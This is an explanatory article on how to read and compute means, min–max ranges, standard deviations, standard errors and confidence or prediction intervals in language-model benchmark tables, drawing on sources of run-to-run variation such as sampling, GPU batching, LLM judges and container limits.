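# Means with min–max ranges in language-model benchmark tables: what a few runs can and cannot show

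## What a mean with a min–max range reports

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models and agents. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it run commands, open files and work through a task in steps. The same model often gets a different score on a second run, because most systems choose each word of an answer partly at random. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation. Some teams therefore run a model on the whole benchmark a few times and report the average score with the lowest and highest.

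Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents, reports some scores as a mean with a min–max range, including scores on the benchmark CORE-Bench. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from published scientific papers. At the Medium level, the agent gets a paper's code and instructions for running it in a ready-made software environment, and has to answer questions about the output. The top row of HAL's *CORE-Bench Medium* page lists the model gpt-4o-2024-05-13 with an accuracy of "55.56% (-2.23/+2.22)" and 3 runs. The score serves here only as an example of the arithmetic, because the model is old and HAL's team has since declared CORE-Bench solved.

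### Reading the cell

The first number is the average of the three scores. The numbers in brackets are the distances from that average to the lowest and highest scores. The lowest score is 53.33%, 2.23 points below the average, and the highest is 57.78%, 2.22 points above it.

A reader can work out all three scores from the mean, the range and the number of tasks. The test set has 45 tasks, each either solved or not, so one task is worth 100/45, or 2.22 points. The lowest run solved 24 tasks and the highest 26. Three times the mean is 166.68, and subtracting the two known runs leaves 55.57, which can only be 25 tasks. Because 24, 25 and 26 are evenly spaced, the "-2.23" is a rounding error.

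The same subtraction works on any cell with three runs. HAL gives gpt-4o-mini 30.37% (-5.93/+5.19), which comes from runs that solved 11, 14 and 16 tasks. With two runs the offsets are always equal, because the mean of two numbers is halfway between them. Two of the 49 rows on HAL's page *CORE-Bench Hard* average two runs. The other 47 come from a single run and have no brackets, so a hurried reader might think their scores do not vary.

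### The basic quantities

A *run* is one complete pass of a model through all the tasks of a benchmark, and gives one score, such as 25 out of 45. The *run mean* is the average over the reported runs, here 55.56%. Most readers care more about the *long-run mean*, the average that unlimited runs under the same setup would approach. Nobody observes it directly. For example, suppose an agent always solves 20 of the 45 tasks, never solves 15, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 10. Its long-run mean is 25 tasks, or 55.56%, but only about one run in four would solve exactly 25.

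The *standard deviation* (SD) is, roughly, the typical distance of a set of values from their mean. To estimate it from n runs, we square each run's distance from the run mean, add up the squares, divide by n − 1 and take the square root. For HAL's three runs, the distances are −2.22, 0 and +2.22 points. The squares add up to 9.88, half of that is 4.94, and the square root is 2.22 points. This is an estimate of the *run SD*, the standard deviation of scores between runs of the same setup. Some papers, such as *Envision* (2025), divide by n instead, which would give 1.81 points for the same runs. Dividing by n makes the estimate 18% smaller with three runs but hardly changes it with a hundred.

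The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an estimate over repetitions of the whole measurement. If HAL's team repeatedly made sets of three runs, the standard error would measure how much the means of those sets varied. We can estimate it by dividing the run SD by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 2.22/√3, or 1.28 points. Increasing the number of runs to twelve, with the same run SD, would reduce the standard error to 0.64 points.

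A *confidence interval* is calculated by a rule whose intervals contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The usual interval for a mean extends on either side of it by the standard error times a multiplier from a statistical table (the t table), which depends on the number of runs. Cumming, Fidler and Vaux (2007), in *Error bars in experimental biology*, put the multiplier at about 2 for ten or more measurements and about 4 for three. The more precise figure for three is 4.30, so the 95% confidence interval for HAL's cell is 55.56 ± 5.52, or from 50.0% to 61.1%. The rule assumes that run scores roughly follow a bell curve, which can't be tested with only three scores.

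An interval's *coverage* is the share of repetitions in which it contains the value it is meant to contain. Cumming and colleagues illustrate this with twenty imaginary laboratories that each perform the same experiment ten times and compute a 95% confidence interval. Eighteen of the twenty intervals contain the true mean, a coverage of 90%. With many more laboratories, coverage would approach 95%. A real laboratory has only its own interval and cannot tell whether it contains the true mean.

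### One notation, four quantities

Some authors print the endpoints of the spread around a mean in brackets, as in 55.56 [53.33, 57.78]. Others print the offsets from the mean, as HAL does, and some set the lower offset as a subscript and the upper one as a superscript. When one number serves for both directions, they write it after a plus/minus sign or as a small subscript after the mean. Plots show the spread as an error bar, a line that extends from the mean in both directions.

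None of these marks has a fixed meaning. Here are four quantities for each of the two HAL rows, calculated from the recovered scores:

| Quantity | GPT-4o (24, 25, 26 tasks) | GPT-4o mini (11, 14, 16 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max range | 55.56 (−2.22/+2.22) | 30.37 (−5.93/+5.19) |
| Run SD | 55.56 ± 2.22 | 30.37 ± 5.59 |
| Standard error | 55.56 ± 1.28 | 30.37 ± 3.23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 55.56 ± 5.52 | 30.37 ± 13.89 |

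The range and the run SD coincide for GPT-4o only because its three scores happen to be evenly spaced. The largest figure in a column is more than four times the smallest, although both come from the same data.

Published work uses all four. In *RecurSciBench* (2026), an agent scores 0.5053 ± 0.0058, where 0.0058 is the standard error over repeated test runs. *SciLENS* (2026) reports the standard deviation across five runs. *K-Bench* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals, and *Envision* gives the highest and lowest of several trials, which it calls "upper and lower bounds". The top row of the version 2.1 leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, shows 83.4% ± 2.2, but the page doesn't explain the ±. A Snorkel AI page on version 2.0 describes that version's ± figures as 95% confidence intervals. If they were standard errors instead, the 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

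Biologists have had the same confusion for longer. *Error bars* reports that the bars in *Nature Methods* in 2012 showed the standard deviation in 45% of cases and the standard error in 49%, while in another 5% the legend did not specify. Readers tend not to ask which type they are looking at. *Revealing undergraduate biology students’ conception of variability and error bars within graphing* reports that when researchers showed biology students graphs that didn't name the type of error bar, only a handful noticed.

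### Describing the runs and inferring beyond them

Cumming and colleagues divide the four quantities into two kinds at the start of their guide. The range and the standard deviation describe the data, while the standard error and the confidence interval are used to make inferences about an unobserved mean.

A min–max range describes the runs that were made. If the best of three runs solved 26 tasks, that stays true whatever later runs score. Using the range to predict that the next run will solve between 24 and 26 tasks is an inference, and an unreliable one. In the constructed example above, where ten of the tasks have an even chance of being solved, a new run falls outside 24 to 26 about a third of the time. Cumming and colleagues warn that a range need not include every possible result, even though it includes every observed one.

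On HAL's *CORE-Bench Medium* page, the note on the accuracy column reads "Confidence intervals show the min-max values across runs". This makes the calculation clear, and the note beside the plot calls the error bars min–max values. But a confidence interval should have a stated coverage, and HAL states none. The range of three runs would contain the long-run mean only about three times in four, if each score is equally likely to fall above or below that mean. Readers who assume the usual 95% will think the score more certain than it is.

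The CORE-Bench paper also ran an agent with the same version of GPT-4o three times on the Medium tasks, and reports 57.78% ± 4.51% as a 95% confidence interval. The only three scores that fit those figures are 25, 26 and 27 tasks. HAL's scores have the same spread, with one run a task below the middle score and one a task above, but the CORE-Bench interval is twice as wide as HAL's range. A reader who took both labels at face value would conclude that HAL had measured the model twice as precisely.

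Even 4.51 is too small by the textbook rule, which gives 5.52 for this spread. Dividing by three instead of two when computing the standard deviation gives 4.51, and the other accuracy intervals in the same table also fit that calculation. Elsewhere in the paper, a chart of the same agent's results by discipline and programming language has error bars of one standard deviation.

The checklist for papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, is meant to prevent this. Under the checklist, as reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state what source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. The last distinction is large with three runs. The mean plus or minus one standard error is then only a 58% confidence interval, as *Common misconceptions about data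 analysis and statistics* points out.

### Why authors print the range

Cost explains much of why teams report a range even though it supports so little inference. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report average costs per evaluation from $13 on the cheapest of nine benchmarks to over $450 on the most expensive. They skipped one model on the most expensive benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. For most of their evaluations, they could afford only a single run. A team that can afford two or three runs wants to show them, and a range does that without suggesting a larger experiment.

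A min–max range also needs no assumption about how scores are distributed, and both of its ends are scores that some run achieved, so neither can be impossible. A confidence interval from very few runs can include impossible values, which the NeurIPS checklist warns against in error bars. For example, one two-run cell on *CORE-Bench Hard* is 6.67% (-2.22/+2.22), from runs that solved two and four tasks. The t multiplier for two runs is 12.7, so the 95% confidence interval goes from −21.6% to 34.9%, though no agent can score below zero. The interval is still a better guide than the range to how little two runs establish about the long-run mean.

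A min–max range is also easy to check, since anyone with the run scores can find the lowest and highest without statistical software. The extremes can also be useful in themselves, because a person who relies on an agent may care how poorly it performs on a bad run. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in data-science agents, uses the gap between the best and worst of three runs as a measure of reliability. On its realistic exam, the gap ranges from a few percent of the mean for some models to a factor of two for others.

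### What readers want from the cell

Readers usually use a benchmark score to learn about more than three particular runs, so they first need to know what varied between the runs. In *SciLENS*, each run used a new random seed for the agent's word choices, while the model that graded the answers ran without randomness. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), each repetition is a newly trained model. A small spread means different things in these two cases. HAL's cell alone does not show what its three runs had in common.

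Readers also want to know where the long-run mean lies and whether the result would hold for other tasks of the same kind. HAL's range does not show whether it would, because all three runs used the same 45 tasks. *K-Bench*'s intervals do address the choice of tasks, because they come from redrawing its 178 tasks at random 2,000 times. But each model attempted each task only once, and *K-Bench* warns that its design cannot separate a model's capability from run-to-run variation.

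Readers usually want to know whether one model is better than another. HAL's three runs of GPT-4o average 55.56%, and three runs of the same model by Siegel and colleagues average 57.78%. If these were two different models, a leaderboard would rank one above the other.

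## Finding out what varied between the runs

A min–max range reflects only what changed between runs, so it doesn't show the effect of anything that stayed the same, however large. For example, if an agent has too little memory in all three runs, its scores may all be low and the range narrow.

### Sampled answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. For an agent, one different token early on can lead to a different command, then a different error message and a different approach to the task.

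Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how far this moves a score. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). They ran each setup ten times. At temperature 1.0, the model DeepSWE-preview scored between 28.8% and 32.4% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points across runs. Across all twelve setups, the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

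A range over such runs includes chance in the model's answers and any numerical or environmental variation between the runs. It omits the effects of the scaffold, the prompt and every other choice that the runs shared.

Six of the twelve setups ran at temperature 0, where token choices should not be random. None of the six had a smaller standard deviation across runs than the same model and scaffold at a normal temperature.

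### Why scores vary at temperature 0

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

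The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model computes its probabilities using a vast number of such sums.

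Something must also change the order from run to run. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the scheduling of parallel operations on the graphics chip (GPU). Thinking Machines quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. When a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last digit, even though many parts of the chip work in parallel.

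The main cause, on this account, is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in a batch depends on how busy the server is. To save time, the software splits its sums differently for small and large batches. The order of the additions used to compute an answer therefore depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment, which an outside user can neither see nor control. When the researchers used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is good evidence that batching caused the differences. These routines are slower, though. A test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions.

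Most rounding differences don't change which token is picked, because one token is clearly ahead, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer. In another answer to the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the software picked "have" instead, and the two answers differed from that point on. A long chain of reasoning gives many chances for such a switch.

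To see the effect on scores, the same researchers ran models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points.

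A range over temperature-0 runs includes these numerical differences to the extent that the server's load or hardware changed between runs. On a dedicated machine with fixed batches, the minimum and maximum may be equal, which would show only that the computation repeats exactly. The range also omits the variation people would see when using the model at its usual temperature.

Temperature 0 can also change the long-run mean. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. A team that chooses temperature 0 to get steadier scores may not get them, and may measure something its readers don't care about.

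### The automatic judge

Many benchmarks use a second language model to grade the answers, and this judge can grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) audited several such benchmarks, including LiveMCPBench, which tests how well agents use outside software tools. They repeatedly ran one setup, with the model MiniMax-M2.7, on all 95 tasks and obtained 23 valid runs. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a run SD of 5.4 points.

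Both the agent's work and its grading varied between these runs. In each run, the agent attempted every task again. The judge then wrote a new list of key points for each task and decided whether the agent's work satisfied them, so the same work could pass or fail depending on how strict the list was. The benchmark includes steps written by people, but the grading software uses them only when the judge fails to produce a list.

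The paper presents the 18.9-point gap as evidence about benchmarks with LLM judges, but its appendix describes the gap as "end-to-end pipeline instability rather than isolated judge noise", so the whole gap can't be attributed to the judge. To measure the judge's variation alone, a team would have to save one set of the agent's work and grade it repeatedly.

Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, graded the same 500 answers five times for a benchmark that asks agents to anticipate where AI research is heading. A method's average score on one type of task moved by at most 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy, and by at most 0.014 for agreement with what later happened in the field. These figures measure only how much the judge's grading varied, and scores could vary much more if the agents made new attempts. The paper calls the results "five-run stability", which a reader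 might take to mean five attempts by the agents.

Neither design reveals mistakes that a judge makes every time. When human experts reviewed 95 LiveMCPBench results, they disagreed with the official verdict on 29 of them. If a judge repeated the same 29 mistakes in every run, the score would be wrong but the range would be no wider.

### The tool environment

An agent usually works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processor time. If the container runs out of memory, the task can fail even if the agent was doing well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels. At the strictest level, the system killed any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended amount, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no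 cap, 0.5% did, and the model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

Fewer crashes explain only part of those 6 points. Raising the cap to three times the recommended amount cut the errors to 2.1%, but the change in success rates was within noise because most of the agents that had crashed were failing anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages, which uses up a small container's memory before they write any solution code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The memory limit partly determines which skill the benchmark tests. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

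A memory cap that applies to every run shifts all the scores together, so the range doesn't show its effect. An overloaded server may slow down one run and not the next, and the range can reflect this if the runs took place under different conditions. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model's response times did, though they had not measured the effect formally. Three runs started together on one afternoon would not show this variation. The engineers recommend spreading runs over several times and days, and being sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

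Environments also change over months. Terminal-Bench (2026) attributes some failures in version 2.0 to drift in the environment, unsuitable resource limits and faulty task descriptions. The maintainers changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, after which no task remained unsolved. For version 4.0, they set time, memory and processor limits using Anthropic's method. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show which results can be reused. If the first number changes, old runs need to be repeated; if the second changes, they need to be regraded; if only the third changes, they remain valid. A range that mixes runs from versions 3.0 and 4.0 would reflect the changes to the benchmark as well as variation in the agent's performance.

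### The prompt, the scaffold and the provider

Runs in one table row normally share a prompt, so their range doesn't show how much the score depends on the prompt. The research group Epoch AI looked at four popular code libraries for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, and found that each used a different prompt, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. It then tried several prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences between settings were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch kept the implementation the same. A range over different prompts also includes the ordinary variation between runs, and only repeated runs of each prompt can separate the two.

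The scaffold has a clearer effect. Epoch AI reports that changing it shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. For open models, the company that hosts the model also affects the score. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch's test counted as wrong answers. If every run goes through the same faulty host, the result is a range around a score that is too low.

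### The training seed

Repeated runs of one trained model cannot show how much its training depended on chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, encountered this problem after training models from several companies to reason in Greek. They compared different training data and methods for weeks before retraining one setup, changing only the training seed. The seed fixed the order of the training data and the starting values of the small add-on they were training.

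Three seeds gave scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. A table would show the mean and range as 73.8 (−5.1/+2.6), and the SD is 4.4 points. The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences between methods that the researchers had been interpreting. They estimated the question-sampling error of their 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and described the training variation as roughly twice as large.

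"Roughly twice" is a loose estimate because it depends heavily on the one low score. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the SD is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The low-scoring model left out the requested final answer line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so part of its drop may come from formatting. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the whole spread to training because they tested at temperature 0. Numerical differences could still have contributed, but Yuan and colleagues' results on MATH500 suggest an effect of about a point, too little to explain a drop of nearly 8.

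*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found the same thing in speech recognition with more seeds. The researchers trained a speech model with six seeds and compared its error rates for different groups of speakers. For the group with the highest error rate, the six models' error rates spanned 4.68 points, while the 95% interval for a single model, calculated by resampling the test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Almost quadrupling the recordings in a test of accents made the interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates nine times narrower, but hardly changed the ratio's SD between seeds. More varied training data did reduce the seed's effect on most measures.

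Whether the range should include training seeds depends on the claim. Repeated runs of a released model are enough to support a claim about that model, because its weights are fixed. A claim that one training method is better than another requires several models trained with each method, no matter how many times each model is tested.

### An upper limit on the run SD

When a paper doesn't explain what varied, the run SD can give a clue. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, and in each run the model solves task i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other tasks. If a solved task counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, the result on task i has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variances of independent results add, so the variance of the average score is the sum of the pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by N².

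Let p be the average of the pᵢ, which is the long-run mean score, and let V be their variance from task to task. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) then works out as p(1 − p) − V. This gives

run SD = √[(p(1 − p) − V)/N] ≤ √[p(1 − p)/N].

The run SD reaches the limit only when the model has the same chance of success on every task (V = 0). The limit also holds for benchmarks with partial credit between 0 and 1, because partial-credit scores vary no more than all-or-nothing scores with the same average.

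Here are the limits for four of the setups discussed so far, with the run mean standing in for p:

| Setup | Tasks | Runs | Run mean | Run SD (points) | Limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, CORE-Bench Medium on HAL | 45 | 3 | 55.6% | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified, temperature 1.0 | 500 | 10 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified, temperature 0 | 500 | 10 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
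| MiniMax-M2.7, LiveMCPBench | 95 | 23 | 69.4% | 5.4 | 4.7 |

Most run SDs should fall well below the limit, because a model passes some tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle-physics software, reports five repeats of its 28 main tasks for each of ten locally run models. In 82.5% of model-task pairs, all five repeats had the same pass or fail result. The run SD averaged 1.3 points, compared with limits of about 7 to 9. Variation can also come mostly from a few tasks. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which reports five repeats on 29 tasks, four tasks produced 71% of the variation between runs of the same task.

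LiveMCPBench is the only benchmark in the table with a run SD above its limit. An excess requires something that pushes the scores of many tasks in the same direction within a run, such as a tool service that fails for an hour or a hosted model that changes between runs. If all 95 tasks were equally hard, a shared disturbance with an SD of about 2.6 points would account for the excess. Chance in the agent's answers cannot explain the excess if it affects each task separately. The changing lists of key points cannot explain it either, since the judge writes a new list for every task.

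The excess could also be luck. If the true run SD were exactly at the limit, 23 runs would give an estimate of 5.4 or more about 15% of the time. The estimate would have to reach about 5.9 to be significant at the usual 5% level. But the 95 tasks are surely not equally hard. In a constructed example where the tasks' chances of success have an SD of 25 points, independent tasks would give a run SD of only 4.0, and an estimate as high as 5.4 would occur less than 1% of the time. The audit's figures therefore suggest a shared disturbance but don't establish one.

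The AIME result at temperature 0 is another borderline case. If answers to the 30 problems flip independently, the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.13 points, whatever the model's accuracy, and reaching 9.13 would require every problem to have a 50% chance of being answered correctly. The standard deviation across the twelve hardware settings was 9.15. Some settings may have raised or lowered the score on many problems together, though twelve settings are too few to be sure.

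The check can indicate that the tasks were not independent, but a run SD below the limit does not show that they were. When tasks differ in difficulty, a shared disturbance can raise the run SD without pushing it past the limit. The check is also unreliable with few runs. If the true run SD is at the limit, an estimate from three runs will exceed the limit more than a third of the time.

Anyone with the results for each task can replace the limit with a closer estimate. For a task that the model solved in c of m runs, c(m − c)/(m(m − 1)) estimates the variance of its result. Adding these variances over all N tasks, taking the square root and dividing by N gives the run SD to expect if the tasks are independent. With three runs, each task whose result changed adds one third to the sum. In a constructed example where the results changed on 12 of 45 tasks, the sum is 4 and its square root is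 2 tasks, or 4.4 points. If the three scores had an SD of 10 points, it would be worth checking the logs for something that affected a whole run.

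## What the range says about the mean, the next run and the spread

Once a reader knows what varied between the runs, probability theory gives the chance that a min–max range contains the long-run mean, and the chance that it contains the score of one more run. The basic formulas assume that the runs are independent, so a lucky score in one doesn't change the chance of a lucky score in another. They also assume that the setup stays the same, so all the runs come from the same distribution, and that this distribution is continuous, so no two runs get exactly the same score. Ties are harmless, but the errors can be serious if the runs are not independent or the setup changes.

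### The long-run mean

It is easiest to start with the long-run median, the score that half of all runs under the setup would exceed. Each run has an even chance of landing above it, like a coin toss. The range misses the median only if all n runs land on the same side. They all land above it with probability (1/2)ⁿ and all below it with the same probability, so

chance that the range contains the long-run median = 1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ.

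The chance that the min–max range contains the median is 50% for two runs, 75% for three, 87.5% for four, 93.8% for five and 96.9% for six. A team therefore needs at least six runs for its range to be a 95% confidence interval for the median. These percentages hold for any shape of distribution, and statisticians have studied such intervals since at least Thompson's *On Confidence Ranges for the Median and Other Expectation Distributions* (1936).

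Benchmark tables report means, and the formula also holds for the long-run mean if the distribution is symmetric. That is often roughly true, because a benchmark score is an average over many tasks. When it isn't, the coverage is lower. Suppose a share q of runs falls below the long-run mean. A range of three runs misses the mean with probability q³ + (1 − q)³, so it contains the mean with probability 3q(1 − q). This is highest when q is one half, at 75%. If occasional bad runs lower the mean so much that 70% of runs score above it, the coverage is 63%.

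In an extreme hypothetical case, an agent scores 70% in 99 runs out of 100 and 0% in the other because its server crashes. Its long-run mean is 69.3%. Three runs will all score 70% about 97% of the time, and the table will then show a range of zero width that misses the mean.

### The next run

Suppose a team makes n + 1 runs and picks one at random to be the "next" run. Each run is equally likely to be the highest, so the chosen one is the highest with probability 1/(n + 1) and the lowest with the same probability. Otherwise it falls inside the range of the other n runs. This gives

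chance that the range contains the next run = 1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With three runs, the chance that the next run falls within the min–max range is 50%. It reaches 90% at 19 runs and 95% at 39. Statisticians call an interval for a future observation a prediction interval. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) gives a more general rule that, for any continuous distribution, the interval from the r-th lowest to the s-th lowest of n observations contains the next one with probability (s − r)/(n + 1).

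Someone replicating a table will probably repeat all of its runs. RDocumentation's *predIntNpar*, a manual page for the statistical software R, gives the chance that all of the next m observations fall inside the range of the first n as n(n − 1)/((n + m)(n + m − 1)). For three published runs and three new ones, this is 6/30, or 20%. An exact replication of a three-run cell will therefore produce at least one score outside the published range 80% of the time, so such a score is not evidence that anything went wrong.

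Predicting the score of the next run requires a prediction interval, not a confidence interval for the mean. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests agents on engineering design, reports three runs of one agent on 26 tasks. Resampling the runs within each task gave a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the overall score, and the paper warns that this interval does not predict the outcome of a new complete run. With enough runs, a confidence interval can become arbitrarily narrow, but adding runs does not reduce the variation from one run to the next.

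Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, use a prediction interval for the mean of m future runs:

run mean ± t × SD × √(1/n + 1/m).

Here t is the multiplier from the t table, and SD is the standard deviation estimated from the n reported runs. The 1/n term accounts for chance variation in the reported mean, and the 1/m term for that in the new runs. HAL's three runs of GPT-4o mini solved 11, 14 and 16 of 45 tasks. The 95% prediction interval is 2.6% to 58.1% for one more run and 10.7% to 50.0% for the mean of three more runs. The printed range, 24.4% to 35.6%, is much narrower because it has only a 50% chance of containing the next run. The formula's 50% prediction interval for one more run is 25.1% to 35.6%, almost the same as the range.

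Blackwell and colleagues tested six models on questions about compass directions. At temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, three repeats were usually enough to make the prediction interval at most 0.01 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that evaluators add repeats until the interval is narrower than some threshold. But evaluators who follow this rule will tend to stop when the first few runs happen to agree, which is when the interval is most likely to be too narrow.

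CORE-Bench's own grading had a problem of this kind. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that the benchmark's makers ran each task's code three times by hand and accepted an agent's answer if it fell within a 95% prediction interval calculated from the three results. On some tasks the three results were identical, so the interval had no width, and the grader rejected correct answers because of tiny rounding differences.

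### Ties, drift and shared conditions

Scores on a benchmark of 45 tasks can take only 46 values, so ties between runs are common. Ties can only raise the chances given above, if a score equal to the minimum or maximum counts as inside the range. In the earlier constructed example, an agent always solves 20 of 45 tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of ten others. The range of three runs then contains the long-run mean 89% of the time instead of 75%, and the next run 64% of the time instead of 50%. On a benchmark where run scores spread over many possible values, ties are rare and the basic formulas are close to correct.

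Drift makes the range a worse guide to both the next run and the long-run mean. If scores are normally distributed and a change in the setup after the third run moves the long-run mean by one standard deviation of the run scores, the chance that the fourth run falls inside the range of the first three drops from 50% to 38%. If the mean moves by two standard deviations, the chance is 17%. If the setup changes between the reported runs, the range reflects both the change and the ordinary variation, and there is no single long-run mean for it to contain.

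Runs can also share a condition that would differ if the whole experiment were repeated. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that solves the 120 visual puzzles of the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. A language model writes a few starting programs for each puzzle, and a search then modifies and combines them. Four repetitions from the same starting programs had an SD of 0.19 puzzles. Three repetitions in which the model wrote new starting programs each time had an SD of 2.24 puzzles.

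The first SD underestimated the whole system's spread by a factor of more than ten. The coverage formulas still applied to the first four repetitions, but only for the long-run mean from that one set of starting programs. Readers usually want the system's mean over all the starting programs the model might write.

### Why the range grows with the number of runs

An extra run can widen a min–max range but never narrow it. A run SD behaves differently, because it settles towards a fixed value as runs accumulate. Leonard Tippett tabulated the expected range of normally distributed samples in 1925. The last column of this table gives modern values from Wan, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size*:

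| Runs | Range contains the long-run median | Range contains the next run | Expected range, in run SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 1.13 |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 1.69 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 60% | 2.06 |
| 5 | 93.8% | 67% | 2.33 |
| 6 | 96.9% | 71% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 82% | 3.08 |

The average range for three runs follows from the average for two. The range of three scores is half the sum of the gaps between the three pairs, so on average it is 1.5 times the gap between two scores, or 1.5 × 1.13 ≈ 1.69.

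Ranges from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. In a constructed example, two models both have a run SD of 1.5 points, but one has two runs and the other has ten. Their expected ranges are 1.7 and 4.6 points, so the second model looks almost three times as variable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured those ranges over ten runs, so a reader who takes them as the usual gap between two runs will expect far too much variation. The run SDs in that experiment went from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The expected range of ten runs is 3.08 SDs, which gives 2.2 points for the smallest SD and 5.5 for the largest, close to the observed ranges.

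Even with equal numbers of runs, the range is a noisy measure of spread. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*, a table for quality control in manufacturing, gives the standard deviation of the range for three normally distributed observations as 0.89 times the SD of a single observation, more than half of the expected range. About 90% of three-run ranges fall between 0.43 and 3.31 run SDs, so the widest of these are nearly eight times the narrowest. If two models have the same true run SD and three runs each, their estimated SDs will differ by a factor of two or more 40% of the time. A table with three runs per model can hardly show that one model's scores vary less than another's.

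The constants in the last column hold only for normal distributions. *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation* (Hartley and David, 1954) gives limits on the ratio of expected range to SD for other distributions. For three runs, the ratio can't exceed 1.73, barely above the value for a normal distribution, but it can be much lower. The agent with the crashing server has a run SD of 7.0 points and an expected three-run range of 2.1 points, a ratio of 0.3.

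### Recovering the runs and the run SD

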